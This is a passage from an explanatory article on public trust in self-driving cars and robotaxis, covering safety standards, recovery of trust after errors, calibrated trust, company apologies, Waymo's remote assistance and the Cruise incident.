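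Blaming the driver could protect the reputation of driver assistance in a way that isn't good for safety. An owner who reads about a sleeping driver hitting a patrol car may conclude that the driver was foolish, and learn nothing about how hard it is to supervise the same system. A driverless taxi has no driver to blame, so its mistakes are more likely to count against the technology.

### How safe is safe enough?

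People say they want automated cars to be much safer than human drivers. Among people in Cox's study who had never ridden in a robotaxi, 64 percent wanted it to be "significantly safer" than a human driver, Marketplace reports. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked residents of a Chinese city whether they would accept different levels of traffic risk from human-driven or self-driving vehicles. Self-driving vehicles had to be about four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for people to tolerate them.

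One reason may be that drivers compare the car with themselves. In YouGov's May poll, 65 percent said a car driven by an average person was currently safer to ride in than a driverless one, and 72 percent said the same of a car they drove themselves. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) argues that this illusion of being above average is slowing the adoption of cars that could save tens of thousands of lives a year. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) tested this idea on 4,566 people and found that overconfidence and a dislike of relying on algorithms both raised the standard people set for the cars, and that these biases were hard to shift.

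However, an impossible standard may not be what keeps people away. Waymo claims in its latest safety report that its cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). By this measure, they would be 1 ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 5.6 times as safe. That is better than Liu, Yang and Xu's participants demanded, although they were judging the risk of death. Yet only 7 percent of Americans in YouGov's poll thought it was safer to ride in a driverless car than in one driven by an average person. Most people either haven't heard Waymo's figures or don't believe them, so lowering their standards would change little.

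Disbelief is sometimes reasonable. The figures come from the company, and Philip Koopman told Infobae that such summaries can work as publicity that plays down rare but embarrassing failures.

Reports of incidents will keep coming even if the cars improve. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that gathered records of hundreds of incidents, including blocked emergency crews and a passenger who escaped through a window after the car drove into floodwater. Waymo replied that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, which can be true even when there are hundreds of them. If one trip in 100,000 produces a video worth sharing, 50,000 trips a week produce one every two weeks, and 500,000 produce five a week. If the cars became twice as reliable during that tenfold growth, somebody who follows the news would still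 see five times as many incidents as before.

### When users see the error themselves

A passenger whose taxi has just driven through a row of cones has much more vivid evidence than someone who reads about it in a newspaper. Slade and his fiancée took an Uber home instead of a Waymo, but that doesn't show whether they will ride in a Waymo again.

In experiments, trust usually falls after an error and then recovers. *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*, a 1992 paper by John Lee and Neville Moray, studied people who ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. Their trust fell when the plant developed a fault and gradually recovered, even when the fault persisted. Johannes Kraus and colleagues found a similar pattern in a driving simulator (*The More You Know*, 2020), where trust grew while the automation worked, fell after a malfunction and recovered during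 further faultless driving.

How fast should it come back? Suppose a user estimates the chance of an error on the next trip by a standard rule of thumb:

**estimated chance = (errors seen + 1) ÷ (trips taken + 2)**

After 200 faultless trips the estimate is 1/202, or about 0.5 percent. An error on the next trip nearly doubles it to 2/203, and the user needs another 201 faultless trips to bring it back to 1/202. Someone who saw the error after only 10 trips needs 11 more to return to their earlier estimate. Recovery should therefore take about as long as the good record before the error, unless the user has other evidence, such as a credible repair. By that standard, someone who regains trust in a car within one drive of an error, after months of good service, probably does so too quickly.

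People sometimes trust an algorithm too little after seeing it make errors. In *Algorithm Aversion*, published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. Those who had seen the model make errors were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore replied in 2019 with *Algorithm Appreciation*, in which people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Whether people had seen the algorithm make errors may explain much of the difference, but these results may not apply to driving, where passengers can physically feel an error.

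The opposite problem, trusting a car too much, can develop without any error. In the Volvo experiment, many drivers who received no reminders soon looked away for long stretches. Ian Reagan and colleagues followed 20 drivers on their normal journeys for *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021). After a month, those who drove a Volvo with lane centring were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. People probably check a little less each week rather than stopping at a fixed point, and nothing happens to correct them.

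### Why trust should match the situation

Reports of incidents would help if they made a Tesla owner look up from a phone, but they would do harm if they lowered trust in a car that deserved more, since some people would drive home tired instead of taking a safer automated taxi. The aim is *calibrated trust*. *Trust in Automation*, a widely used 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See, describes this as a match between a person's trust and what the automation can do.

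A single level of trust can't match a car's reliability everywhere if that reliability varies. Suppose that a supervised car handles 99.99 percent of ordinary stretches of motorway without a dangerous error but only 95 percent of coned-off ones, and that its driver meets 1,000 ordinary stretches for every coned-off one. On average, the car makes a dangerous error about once in 6,700 stretches. A driver who relies on that average will be relaxed at the cones, where the chance of an error is one in 20, more than 300 times the average.

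Some people's trust depends on driving conditions. In YouGov's trust poll, 29 percent said they would be comfortable in a driverless taxi only in good weather. Trust also varies with the purpose of the trip. J.D. Power found in 2026 that 54 percent of people had high trust in self-driving vehicles for an errand such as picking up food, compared with 31 percent for transporting children. A car drives no worse with children in it, but parents have more to lose, so it makes sense that they are less willing to use it, even if they think it drives just as well.

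A passenger can do less with calibrated trust than a supervising driver can. A passenger who knows that the car handles construction zones poorly still can't brake, but might avoid a freeway route or find the support button before the ride starts. This may help explain why three in four people in the TBD National Center survey wanted to be able to take control if something went wrong.

### Explanations and apologies

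After an error, a company can explain what happened, apologise, promise a repair or say nothing. Most experiments on explanations concern ordinary driving. In *Why did my car just do that?*, published in 2015, Jeamin Koo and colleagues had 64 people drive a simulated car that braked automatically and sometimes played a spoken message. Telling people what the car was doing ("car is braking") made them drive worse, and telling them why ("obstacle ahead") worked better. People drove most safely when they heard both, but this annoyed them.

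Na Du and colleagues found in *Look who's talking now* (2019) that people trusted an automated car more when it explained an action beforehand than when it explained it afterwards. A car can't explain a silent failure beforehand, so the company has to explain it after somebody has studied the logs.

Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner tested apologies from a robot that had guided people badly and then offered to guide them out of a simulated emergency (*Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, 2015). An apology did little straight after the mistake but worked better when people were about to decide whether to follow the robot again. A robotaxi company might therefore do better to apologize in the app just before the customer's next booking than to call as the passenger leaves the car.

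Such a message would be manipulative if the fault were still there. An apology or a soothing display that restores trust without any improvement in the car makes calibration worse. Before booking again, a customer needs to know whether the company has found the cause, whether the repair has worked on the road and which routes it covers. After the closed-lane incursions resumed in October, Waymo would have had to tell customers who had returned to its freeway service in the summer, if it were to write to them honestly, that the June repair had not been enough.

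### Who is driving the car?

In February 2026, Waymo told Congress that some of the people who assist its cars are based in the Philippines. A story then spread that distorted their advisory role, claiming that they were driving the cars. Waymo explained the role two weeks later in a letter to Senator Markey, and Reuters reported it accurately, but the distorted story had already spread. Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman, asked the Transportation Department to investigate "remote vehicle operators" in the Philippines.

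The story was wrong about the driving, but the public had known little about Waymo's remote assistance. Waymo had described the practice in a 2024 blog post, but its staffing levels and the share of its workers abroad were much less familiar. The day before the testimony, Markey had complained that the company made little information public. Someone who had believed that driverless taxis had no human help could reasonably feel misled on learning of an office in another country, even from an accurate report.

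More openness might also have reassured people. In YouGov's May poll, 49 percent named a lack of human assistance as a disadvantage of driverless taxis. Some of them might be pleased to learn that remote staff can respond when the car requests help, while others would worry about who those staff are and where they work. Nobody yet knows which reaction is more common. J.D. Power's *U.S. Robotaxi Experience Study* (2026) includes new questions about how people perceive remote-operator support, which should help answer this. A more precise test would be to tell one random group that remote staff "advise" the car, tell another that they "drive" it, give a third no information, and then compare how willing each group is to ride.

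Public data on remote help has begun to improve. Hubbard reports that Waymo's filings with its California regulator for July to September 2026 list 161,824 remote-assistance stops, about one for every 200 miles driven. The companies had all declined to give Markey such a figure. Waymo's count probably leaves out questions that a car asked while it was moving, and it doesn't include how many answers were wrong. The filings still show that people help the cars every day and that nobody steers them all the time.

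Research on human misconduct suggests that companies do better to reveal bad news themselves. In *Stormy Weather* (2003), Laura Arpan and Donnalyn Pompper found that an organisation gained credibility by announcing its own crisis before others did. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Peter Kim and colleagues found that an apology repaired trust better than a denial when the failure was one of competence. A denial worked better when somebody's honesty was in question, but it backfired if evidence of guilt emerged later.

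Automated cars record almost everything they do, so there is usually evidence when a company is at fault. The Cruise incident began as a failure of competence, when a car misjudged where it had hit a person and dragged them. The company's silence about the dragging then called its honesty into question too. Cruise lost the trust of the regulators who decided whether its cars could drive, and they responded severely. The results of AAA's national surveys barely changed, so if the concealment did damage public trust in the technology, the damage was too small, too local or too brief to show up in them.
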